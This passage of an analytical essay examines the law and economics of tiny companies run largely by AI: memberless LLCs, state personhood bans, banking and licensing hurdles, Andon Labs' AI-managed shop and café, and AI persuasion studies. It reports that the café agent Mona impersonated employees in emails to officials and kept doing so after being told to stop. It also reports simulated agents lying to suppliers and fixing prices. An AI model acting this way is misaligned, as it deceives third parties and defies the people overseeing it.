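In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, describes how a founder could give software the practical use of legal personality without any new law. The founder creates an LLC with herself as the only member. She has it adopt an operating agreement, the contract that governs an LLC, under which the company does whatever a particular software system decides. She then transfers the system to the company and gives up her membership. The company can still own property, sign contracts and go to court, but no human governs it from the inside.

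In this scheme the LLC, not the software, is the legal person, and the software supplies the LLC's decisions. The software does not have to be intelligent, as long as a court can verify what it decided.

Nearly all the controversy is about the founder's departure. The model statute behind the LLC laws of more than twenty states dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern (2019) argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that the operating agreement can override this rule. New York's statute sets the limit at 180 days or whatever other period the agreement provides.

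Matthew Scherer, the main critic of this reading, thinks courts wouldn't tolerate the result. As Bayern presents the objection, the words of the statutes may allow a company without members, but their purpose plainly doesn't, and judges would treat the scheme like any other technical abuse. Lynn LoPucki, another critic, is more worried about what such companies might do, and writes that the survival of the human race may depend on rejecting Bayern's premises. That worry is a reason to change the law, but it doesn't show what the law is now.

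Bayern has several replies to Scherer. Lawyers once regarded single-owner companies as a loophole, but they are now common. It is also hard to see who would sue. A homeowner who sells her house to an LLC and later finds out that software runs it has lost nothing, and a court has little reason to return the house and let her keep the money. Judges would also struggle to draw a line, because an LLC might have thousands of members who can act only unanimously, and in practice nobody would govern that company either. If a statute does require members, two companies could each be a member of the other. One permissive state could be enough, because American states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed.

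Bayern has made it hard to say exactly which rule the scheme breaks, but the argument rests on the wording of statutes, and a court could still decide that the legislature meant something else. Bayern accepts that legislatures could close the gap at any time, that such a company would face the same regulation as any other, and that a state could sue to dissolve it.

This dispute matters less to a small group than to someone who wants a company without members, so that the business keeps running with nobody in a position to stop it. The pharmacist and the programmers can let AI make nearly all their company's decisions and remain its members, and Bayern points out that one cooperative human is enough.

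### State laws against AI personhood

At least four American states had enacted laws against legal personhood for AI by late 2026. Idaho's was the first, in July 2022, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review. North Dakota's took effect on 12 April 2023, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *2023 North Dakota Century Code Title Summaries*, and Utah's on 1 May 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with Public Chapter 781. The bill-tracking site FastDemocracy lists a vote of 93 to 2 on the bill.

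Other states have considered denying AI legal personhood but have not yet enacted a law. Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but LegiPlex's *Oklahoma House Bill HB3546* (2026) lists no step after a referral on 1 April. Ohio's bill, described on the Ohio Legislature's page *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*, was still in a House committee in March. Missouri's bills died when the legislature adjourned, according to Ungovr (2026), an online guide to state law. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that in September a Kentucky representative, Adrielle Camuel, proposed a law that would also stop anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

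None of the four laws would clearly stop Bayern's company. North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1361* excludes artificial intelligence from the definition of a person but keeps organizations in it, and an LLC is an organization no matter who makes its decisions. Tennessee's law excludes algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine", but an LLC is none of these. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* section denies personhood to AI but preserves the status of organizations and business entities that Idaho law recognized before July 2022.

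Utah's law is the broadest. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* chapter (2024) bars courts, the legislature and other state bodies with rulemaking or judicial powers from granting AI legal personhood or recognizing it as a legal person. The chapter defines legal personhood to include the rights of persons other than individuals, such as companies. A Utah judge might conclude that enforcing a contract for an LLC with no members and a software manager amounts to recognizing the software as a legal person, or might equally treat the LLC as an ordinary company with an unusual operating agreement.

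The Utah law may not survive in its present form. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for the legal rights of animals, sued to challenge it in January 2025. The group objects that the legislature has dictated legal conclusions that courts should reach themselves, as Davis (2025) explains on its behalf. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

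Legislators' stated reasons suggest they would not drop these rules once AI became competent enough. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting blame for accidents onto their AI. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) objected to AI systems that had run for office or become chief executives, and a more capable system would hardly reassure people who object to that. Tony Rost complains in the Regulatory Review article that none of the laws and bills contains an expiry date or any mechanism for scientific review. But an ordinary majority can repeal an ordinary statute, and legislatures have made more surprising changes to company law before.

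### Ooki DAO and the cost of having no company

Forming a company is cheap, but some groups operate without one. The best known is Ooki DAO, which governed a platform for trading with borrowed money. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group whose members decide by voting with crypto tokens, usually through software that carries out the result.

In September 2022 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sued Ooki DAO in a federal court in California, alleging that it was running an illegal trading platform and acting as an unregistered broker. According to CryptoNewz's *US CFTC Wins Precedent Setting Case Against Ooki DAO*, the charges also included a failure to carry out know-your-customer checks, which banks and other financial firms must use to identify the people behind an account.

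The court first had to decide whether there was anyone to sue. The CFTC argued that the token holders who governed the platform together made up an unincorporated association, the legal term for a group that has a common purpose but no company. Judge William Orrick accepted this when he ruled that the CFTC had properly served the DAO with the lawsuit, as Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence* explains. The statute that the CFTC enforces applies to any "person" and counts associations as persons, so in June 2023 the court held that the DAO itself could be liable, according to Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person* (2023). The court ordered the DAO to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and had its website shut down, as Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Claims Precedent Setting Legal Victory in Ooki DAO Litigation* reports.

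So the group was still subject to the law without a company, and its members lacked the protection a company would have given them. Suppose ten people run a platform through an LLC that has $50,000, and a court orders the LLC to pay $643,542. The creditor can normally collect only the $50,000, unless some of the ten broke the law personally. If the ten had never formed a company, a court might treat them as partners, and in an ordinary American partnership each partner can owe the whole debt. A member who owned a house could lose it over decisions that the other nine had voted for.

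This risk also made it hard for the DAO to defend itself. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* quotes a lawyer, Jason Civalleri, who explained that anyone who appeared in court for the DAO would thereby identify themselves as a member, and might become personally liable. Nobody appeared, and the CFTC won by default. (A company can send a lawyer without exposing its shareholders. Bayern's software would need some way of hiring one too, or it would lose every case in the same manner.)

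The CFTC called the decision precedent-setting, which somewhat overstates its weight. Greenberg Traurig's *In Decentralized Finance DAOs Are People Too* notes that the case wasn't decided on the merits, since the DAO never answered the complaint. A court that heard a proper defence might define membership more narrowly. The order was also against the DAO, not any named token holder, so the members' exposure remains a risk that lawyers infer from the ruling. The judgment was for $643,542, but it doesn't show whether anyone paid.

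### Bank accounts

Once the pharmacist and the programmers have a company, they can apply for a bank account. A registrar has to accept a valid filing, but a bank can generally decline a new business it doesn't want as a customer, and can close the account later.

Under know-your-customer rules in the United States, a bank that opens an account for a company must normally identify every individual who owns 25% or more of it, and one individual who controls or manages it. A company without members would have no owners to name, but it would still need a controlling individual, and software doesn't qualify. I think this is a more serious practical obstacle to Bayern's company than any of the four state laws, because the buyer's bank has to ask who governs the company, even though the homeowner in Bayern's example may never ask.

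However, the rules require very few people. One founder can satisfy them for a company with a thousand AI agents, because the agents aren't customers of the bank. Similarly, Visa and Mastercard each introduced schemes in 2025 that let an AI agent pay with credentials tied to a cardholder whom a bank has already checked. The agent can choose the product and complete the purchase, but the account belongs to the cardholder. A small group that has passed the checks can therefore let AI do much of its buying and selling, but better agents don't help a group that has failed them.

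AI should help a business apply for a bank account. A bank may want a business plan, a description of expected payments and an explanation of where the money comes from, and AI can prepare all of these well. But a better-written application won't help if the bank turns the business down because the whole industry looks risky, or because monitoring a small account costs more than it earns.

It is hard to establish how often banks refuse or close accounts. Banks seldom publish their refusals, and American law bars them from telling a customer that they have reported a transaction as suspicious, so even the customer may not know why an account was closed. The rules are consistent with a bank turning away one new firm in a hundred or one in five, so the law alone can't establish whether getting a bank account is a major obstacle for small groups or a trivial one.

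Legislators could make a bank's refusal matter less. In France, a company that a bank has turned away can ask the central bank to designate another bank that must provide basic services. The identity checks still apply, but a group that can pass them doesn't depend on any one bank's goodwill. A group that handles other people's money may also have to carry out such checks on its own customers. Ooki DAO allegedly failed to do this, among other things.

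### Licences for work that AI does

A group that can open a bank account may still not be allowed to do its work. Ordinarily, a licensed professional must decide whether to renew a prescription, so the pharmacist and the programmers would need either a human prescriber or an exception.

The Utah Code (2024) provides for a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which lets a participant use AI despite a law or rule that might otherwise prevent it. In January 2026 the state announced such an agreement with Doctronic, a health company. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the arrangement as the first state-approved program in the country in which an AI system legally takes part in decisions about prescription renewals. Patients pay $4 for each renewal.

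The exception is narrow. The AI Institute for Gastroenterology's *Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* describes a 12-month pilot, begun in October 2025, that covers refills of 30 to 90 days for medicines the patient already takes. It excludes controlled substances, and the system must pass any clinical concern to a clinician. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must also check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and about 10% of later renewals go to a random safety review. If Doctronic renewed 10,000 prescriptions in one class, people would review about 1,225, or 12%. If it renewed only 1,000, they would review about 325, or nearly a third. A small provider therefore pays for more human checking per renewal, much like the small firms with fixed compliance costs.

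The terms can also become harder to meet. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should depend on access to the electronic health record kept by a patient's regular doctor. Such access might make renewals safer, but even a company with an excellent AI system would then need the cooperation of whoever holds the records.

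In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors and law firms in England and Wales, authorized Garfield.Law, a firm whose services come from an AI litigation assistant. In *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm*, the regulator says that the assistant guides businesses through the small claims process, up to trial, to recover unpaid debts. Named solicitors remain accountable for the firm's work, as Scottish Legal News' *England* reports. Utah, by contrast, relaxed a rule about who may make a decision.

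Garfield is an encouraging example for small groups. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, it was the idea of an experienced commercial litigator, Philip Young, and a quantum physicist. They didn't need a large partnership, but it surely helped that one of them had already co-founded a law firm. Three programmers with the same software would have had to find a solicitor willing to be accountable for it.

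Since July 2026, Tennessee has barred anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising it as able to act as a qualified mental health professional. Private parties can sue over violations, according to LexBlog (2026). A company may still be able to sell a chatbot that people talk to about their troubles, but it can't claim a professional's standing for it.

In both openings, the harm from mistakes should usually be limited. Garfield began with debts of up to £10,000, and Doctronic with medicines that a patient already takes. They don't show that regulators will soon let AI perform surgery or defend people accused of murder. We also can't tell from these cases how many small groups have tried, because successful applicants get press releases and companies that a regulator discourages at the first meeting generally don't.

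### Losing permission

A regulator can also narrow a licence it has already granted. On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on a Californian highway, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Similar incidents had happened before, and a video had circulated of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety".

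The DMV's freeway order changed both permits Waymo relied on, one for carrying passengers and one for driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The order will last until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). Although it covers only California, Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market where it offered them. This was the company's second freeway halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

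Waymo is about as well placed to keep a permit as any company in the business. It belongs to Alphabet, which can afford all the lawyers and engineers it wants. By Waymo's own analyses, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But that good average didn't resolve the regulator's concern about a particular failure.

This seems to show that size doesn't much help a company keep a licence, though it does help a company survive losing one. Waymo could go on carrying passengers on city streets while its engineers worked on the problem. If Utah suspended the pharmacist and the programmers' only permit, their company would have no sales and would last only as long as its savings.

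## Field trials: businesses run by AI agents or by two people

The law lets one cooperative human leave nearly all of a company's decisions to AI. Andon Labs has been testing, with real money, whether a business run that way can pay its rent. The San Francisco start-up mainly runs safety tests on AI models before their developers release them, but it has also given AI agents vending machines, a shop and a café to manage. By contrast, two people ran Medvi, an American company that sells weight-loss drugs online and had reported sales of $401 million in 2025.

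### The vending machines

Andon started with a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine for a year. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by the company, reports that models in late 2024 could hardly carry out a sequence of actions. One tried to contact the FBI after concluding that somebody had hacked its bank account. By May 2025, Claude Opus 4 had beaten the human baseline.

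The first real machine was in Anthropic's office. In *Project Vend*, Willison describes how Anthropic and Andon gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a notes tool, web search and control over prices, and told it to make a profit. It did badly, turning down good deals and letting a customer talk it into giving away tungsten cubes. *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that Wall Street Journal staff quickly manipulated a similar machine in their newsroom.

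In a second phase in late 2025, weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared, according to the company blog IntuitionLabs. Anthropic and Andon had used newer models, but they had also added a customer database and a better browser, and put a second agent in charge of the first as chief executive, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the models.

An office vending machine is also an unusually easy business to run, because it needs no shop lease or counter staff and its customers are already in the building.

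### Luna's shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon opened Andon Market, a small shop managed by an AI agent called Luna. Andon signed a three-year lease and provided a budget of $100,000, a company payment card and an internet connection. Luna's task was to set up a shop that would earn more than it spent. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. It monitors the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line.

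Humans do the physical work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants who greet customers and restock the shelves. Customers have to call Luna to complete a purchase, but only because Andon wants them to experience it, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. One employee told the newsletter that her phone interview went smoothly, except that Luna didn't disclose that it was an AI until near the end.

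*On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name, gives examples of decisions that no human approved first, including orders for tinned seafood, deals to sell art on consignment and changes to work schedules. When a checkout tool broke, the agent referred the problem to its human "Board". The post also includes the line "if this store fails, it's my failure". This is legally wrong, because Luna owns nothing, and if the shop closed, the landlord would seek the rest of the rent from Andon.

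The shop's first dismissal, in August, shows how much the agent still relied on people. An employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but no longer applied it, and had responded with warnings and extra training. Andon's staff eventually told it to search its memory for its rules and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which Andon's staff reviewed and carried out. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

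According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna had predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The founders were right, as the shop had made sales but no profit by August. Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that it was still losing money in mid-September, though the employees seemed content.

### Mona's café in Stockholm

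Andon Café also opened in April 2026, with an agent called Mona that initially ran on Google's Gemini. Andon signed the lease and sent it to Mona, which turned it into a list of tasks, such as registering a food business and getting the landlord's approvals. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes how Mona then advertised on LinkedIn and Indeed, rejected applicants without enough coffee experience, interviewed others and hired two baristas. Mona also arranged the electricity and internet and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026).

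Mona could also make deals. One customer who wanted to give away free coffee paid $952 for 300 vouchers, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700, in its first two weeks.

The baristas make and serve the coffee and get instructions over Slack, a workplace messaging service. An Andon employee who lives nearby handles the register and technical problems. Card payments go through a terminal from Worldline (2026), an established payments company.

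Reports differ on how much money the café started with. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported a budget of a little over $21,000, of which less than $5,000 remained in May. In June, a screen in the café showed a starting balance of 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) and a current balance of 18,486 kronor, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop*. The balance had fallen 94% in under three months, but much of the early spending went on one-time setup costs, so the drop overstates the café's day-to-day losses.

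The café's later results are harder to excuse. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that it drew 50 to 80 customers a day early on. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

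If each purchase comes to $8, ten a day bring in $80, compared with about $330 a day in the first two weeks. An AI manager that costs $80 a day may still be cheaper than a human one, but even a free manager wouldn't make this café profitable, because $80 a day doesn't cover a barista's wages, let alone the rent.

### Mistakes that better models may fix

Many of Mona's mistakes were memory failures. The agent ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves, and placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and then paid for emergency deliveries. Hanna Petersson of Andon's technical staff blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Once an old order drops out of the window, the agent can't take it into account without looking it up. Luna's neglect of its attendance policy seems to have had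 the same cause.

Other mistakes came from not knowing the building. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but dropped the idea when the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday without giving the driver a key or a door code.

These problems should mostly be temporary. An agent can keep a better stock list and ask whether there is a stove. Andon says both businesses improve with each new model, though this is its impression rather than a measurement. When Andon replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, a barista noticed that Mona began checking supplies down to the box and asking whether anyone had tried to sell customers cinnamon buns. On the day Nextgov/FCW's reporter visited, most of the menu was unavailable, and there were no cinnamon buns because Mona hadn't ordered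 any. Mona may have been saving money rather than forgetting to order, since over 90% of the money was gone.

No published result from either business used the best current AI. Fable 5.2 came out only in November, so the trials may understate what an agent could do now. It is also unclear whether bad management or a bad business caused the losses. Many new cafés with human managers lose money in their first year, and Andon has no human-run café with the same budget on a similar street for comparison. The vending machines became profitable, while the shop and café, which pay rent and wages, did not. This fits the view that physical costs are now the larger obstacle, but shops are also harder to manage than vending machines.

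Publicity affects the results in both directions. Some early customers came because an AI ran the place, which raised sales for a while, but requiring people to phone an AI before paying probably reduces sales. Andon says the café is meant to expose how AI agents fail and isn't a commercial venture. Its founders also want the public to see that AI is more than a chatbot. Andon therefore has good reason to report failures such as the exploding eggs, and less reason than an ordinary business to close a shop that loses money.

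More cases may come soon. In September Andon offered outsiders a research preview of Pion, the system behind its agents. Pion gives an agent email, a phone, banking and a browser. Users can give it an existing business or a new idea, so Andon hopes to learn about many more industries than it could enter itself.

### Steps that need a recognized human

Luna and Mona couldn't have signed a lease even with better memory, because a landlord wants a tenant who owns assets and whom a court can order to pay. Andon was the tenant in both cities.

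Andon is also the formal employer of everyone who works in the two businesses. Fortune (2026) quotes Andon's explanation that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". Andon did this partly to protect the workers, but someone had to be the employer in any case. One of Mona's baristas said Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, didn't remember his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for supplies himself. Swedish labour authorities examined the café and it passed. If they had found violations, they would have needed a person or company to hold responsible.

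BankID is a Swedish electronic identity that banks issue to individuals, and many Swedes use it to deal with public offices. An AI agent can't get one, so a human has to log in to any service that requires one. But *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account of a police website that accepted applications for outdoor seating without BankID. Mona, the AI agent, applied there with a sketch of a street it had never seen. The police sent the sketch back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit. So whether an office requires a human can depend on its website's design.

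Mona also wrote to the city's alcohol licensing department under an Andon employee's name. Its stated reason was that officials would answer a human faster. Andon told it to stop, but it did so again under another employee's name.

This shows that a name at the bottom of an email is a very weak check, since anyone can type one. The agent was acting on a guess about the officials, so the episode doesn't show that they would have ignored an AI. Even if they had replied quickly, the department would still have had to decide whether the company behind the application was fit to sell alcohol before granting a licence. If something went wrong, it might question an employee who had never seen the emails.

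Impersonation could make the human requirement stricter. Willison objects that experiments like this take time from people who never agreed to take part, such as the police officer who checked the sketch and the suppliers who got messages headed "EMERGENCY". This is speculative, but an office that receives enough applications from agents might reasonably start asking for BankID, in which case more capable agents would have led to more identity checks.

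Andon's simulations suggest another reason to want a responsible human. When several models competed, Claude models lied to suppliers, invented quotes from competitors and fixed prices with rival agents far more often than other developers' models. One of them, Mythos, made a competitor dependent on it for supplies and could then dictate the competitor's prices. GPT-5.5 did almost nothing improper and won its round by charging less. If an agent fixed prices in a real market, the authorities would pursue the company that deployed it.

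As with bank accounts, one founder and one company can meet these requirements for any number of agents. The rent, the wages and the shortage of customers would be much bigger problems for a small group.

### Medvi's rented doctors and pharmacies

Medvi, whose telehealth business connects patients with prescribers online, avoided most of these costs by contracting with two other companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop. They supplied the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance work, so Medvi could sell prescription drugs without employing a doctor or owning a pharmacy.

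Sales of $401 million come to about $200 million for each of the two people, but the business needs the work of far more than two. Suppose the average order was $200 and a doctor spent five minutes on each. Reviewing two million orders would then take about 167,000 hours, or more than 90 doctors working full time, in addition to pharmacists and packers. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would give a figure far above two. AI and rented services seem to have removed the need for a small firm to employ such people itself.

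Renting also creates the dependence that Hart describes. Suppose that out of every $100 in sales, a firm like Medvi pays $65 to its suppliers and $25 for advertising, and keeps $10. If the suppliers raised their charges by 10%, they would take another $6.50, and the firm's profit would fall by 65%. A firm with two suppliers can threaten to move its business from one to the other, and neither would want to lose such a large customer. But if both left, two people with excellent AI couldn't legally replace them, at least not quickly.

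Medvi found it harder to outsource responsibility than to hire outside doctors. In February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, sent the company a warning letter. Moon, Alkire and Close list Medvi among the recipients of a large batch of letters about compounded GLP-1 drugs. GLP-1 drugs treat diabetes and obesity, and compounded versions are ones that a pharmacy prepares itself instead of dispensing the manufacturer's approved product.

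The FDA announced 30 such letters on 3 March. According to AmSpa's *FDA Targets Telehealth Compounded GLP-1 Marketing in New Warning Letters* (2026), the agency alleged that the companies had implied that their products were the same as approved drugs and had obscured where the products came from. It objected that some companies' branding suggested that they compounded the drugs themselves, when outside pharmacies did.

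These complaints were about what companies put on their websites, which a tiny firm with AI typically writes for itself. The firm running the website received the letter, regardless of who had prepared the drug. A firm can easily publish a thousand product claims with AI, but it is still answerable for them.

In a warning letter, the FDA tells a company what it thinks is unlawful, gives the company a chance to respond, and threatens stronger measures if it doesn't. The letter is not a fine or a court ruling. Plaintiffs have also sued Medvi, though their claims are still allegations. Still, large sales make a company worth suing, while a start-up with too little money to pay a judgment generally isn't. How much a plaintiff could collect would depend on how much of the $401 million Medvi kept after paying its suppliers.

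The FDA published another 25 letters to telehealth companies on 16 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026). Some of the companies had said their drugs came from an "FDA-approved pharmacy". McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA takes aim at misleading claims for compounded GLP-1 drugs* (2026) reports that the agency had sent more than 40 similar letters in late 2025, which brings the total to at least 95 in well under a year.

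Being small therefore gave these firms little protection from the regulator, which can easily inspect a website from a desk. The FDA's *Viv Health, Inc. dba VIV RX* (2026), a letter to another company in the February batch, refers to a review of its website two months earlier. AI can help agencies read websites as well as help companies write them, so watching hundreds of tiny firms should also take less work.

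The number of letters also suggests that many companies can rent much the same services. If so, renting a licence gives no firm a lasting advantage, and a firm like Medvi has to keep winning customers through advertising while its suppliers also earn money from its competitors. Medvi is famous because it grew so much, so its sales tell us little about how a typical two-person firm would do with the same suppliers.

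Medvi is good evidence that a very small group can reach enormous sales without holding the licences or physical assets its business depends on, but much weaker evidence that such a group has economic power of its own. Its suppliers can raise their prices or leave, and the FDA can object to its advertising. Pharmacies are also allowed to compound the drugs it sells only under certain conditions. If regulators tightened those conditions, Medvi would have to find something else to sell, while its suppliers could use their doctors and pharmacies for other treatments.

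## Experiments on trust when persuasive content is cheap

Medvi could publish convincing product pages at almost no cost, and so could any competitor that contracted with the same doctors and pharmacies. A patient who compares ten such websites learns little from how well each one is written. Good writing used to help people decide whom to trust, but AI seems to be making it less useful for that, even though AI is very good at changing people's minds.

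### Why a tailored application used to be informative

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an employer who can't see applicants' ability can still infer it from what they do. An act is informative if it is easier for people who have a certain quality than for people who lack it. A costly signal is an act that others believe because it would be too hard for someone without the quality it shows.

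Suppose a job is worth 100 units of effort to any applicant. Writing a tailored application takes 40 units for a good match, who already knows the subject, and 120 for a poor match, who would have to learn it first. If the application secured the job, a good match would gain 60 and a poor match would lose 20. Only good matches therefore apply, and the employer can rely on the application without checking its contents.

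If AI cuts both costs to about 1, either kind of applicant would gain 99, so everyone applies. If 30 of every 100 possible applicants are good matches, the chance that a given applicant is a good match falls from 100% to 30%. That is the same as the share among all possible applicants, so the applications no longer help the employer pick out good matches. The employer also has more of them to read, because at a cost of 1 it is worth applying for any job with more than a 1% chance of success.

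The signal works only while the job is worth more than the effort a good match needs to apply and less than the effort a bad match needs. If AI cut those efforts to 1 and 3 instead, the employer could restore the signal by asking for fifty times as much writing. Applying would then take a good match 50 and a bad match 150, so only good matches would apply, but each would spend more than the 40 she spent before AI. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, finds the same problem in a more general model, where the extra effort needed to stand out can exceed all the effort AI saves.

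### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested Spence's idea with records from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. They studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model graded each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how well it fitted the job. Proposals that freelancers had copied almost entirely from their own earlier ones got no credit for tailoring. The platform's click data showed how long freelancers spent on most applications.

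Before ChatGPT, proposals worked much as Spence's theory predicts. Workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better and were more likely to earn five stars if hired. Raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. The average proposal took only about a minute and a half.

In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Proposals from the tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, the ones workers spent less time on tended to score higher. By the spring of 2024, one standard deviation of tailoring was worth only $15, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would do the job well.

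Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. Employers would hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tend to have higher costs, so they struggle to compete when price is nearly all that distinguishes applicants. Average wages would fall by 5%, but employers would lose little, because lower prices would roughly make up for poorer work.

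The simulation probably overstates what had happened by 2024, since employers still gave tailored proposals some weight. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the launch of the same tool and found that the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%, with the largest drop among experienced employers. But it found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion in the first five months. Employers may have coped by using other information, as the correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%.

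### When AI makes applicants easier to judge

In Spence's theory, whether easier writing hides ability depends on whom AI helps more. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with or without ChatGPT, and employers and investors judged their expertise. The researchers knew each writer's background, so they could measure the evaluators' errors. ChatGPT increased these errors by 4% to 9%. Evaluators also wanted more of the costlier checks, such as background investigations.

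However, ChatGPT made the evaluators more accurate when the writers came from non-English-speaking countries, because it improved experts' pitches more than non-experts'. Presumably some of these experts knew their subject well but couldn't express it well in English. An outside group whose members are able but write badly could benefit in the same way.

Some reviewers may continue to reward polish even after AI has made it easy to produce. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined grant proposals from two large universities, comparing proposals by the same researcher. Heavier use of AI was associated with a success rate about 4 percentage points higher at the National Institutes of Health, but there was no clear association at the National Science Foundation. Proposals that used more AI were also more similar to projects the agencies had recently funded.

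These are correlations, and AI may have made some proposals clearer. But if reviewers are only rewarding polish, the advantage should shrink as more applicants use AI, so small groups that adopt it early would benefit only for a while.

### AI is still good at changing minds

A cover letter is evidence about its writer, so it becomes less useful when AI lets anyone produce the same letter. But readers can find an argument about housing policy convincing without knowing anything about who wrote it. This helps explain why AI can make cover letters less useful and still be highly persuasive.

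In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after. In the average condition, the AI moved them 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, relative to people who had no such conversation. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

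The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims. Tailoring the conversation to the person added less than half a point on average. The settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. About 30% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions, compared with 16% on average.

A small group wouldn't necessarily need a leading company's best model to produce persuasive content. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. With this model choosing among its replies, a small open model became as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

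AI can also be more persuasive than people who persuade for a living. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had prepared for hours and could win cash bonuses. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

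Speed seems to be the main reason. AI replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had extra coaching. The number of claims seemed to matter more than whether they were true, and participants were very poor at identifying which persuaders had misinformed them.

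These effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the later contests, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but it kept a small lead because the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign might need to keep talking to the same people, and unlike the researchers, it can't normally pay them to listen.

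### Winning an argument and winning trust

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a short conversation with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address. But the versions of AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. The signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mostly among people who disagreed. A group that uses AI to mobilize its sympathizers may therefore win over few new ones.

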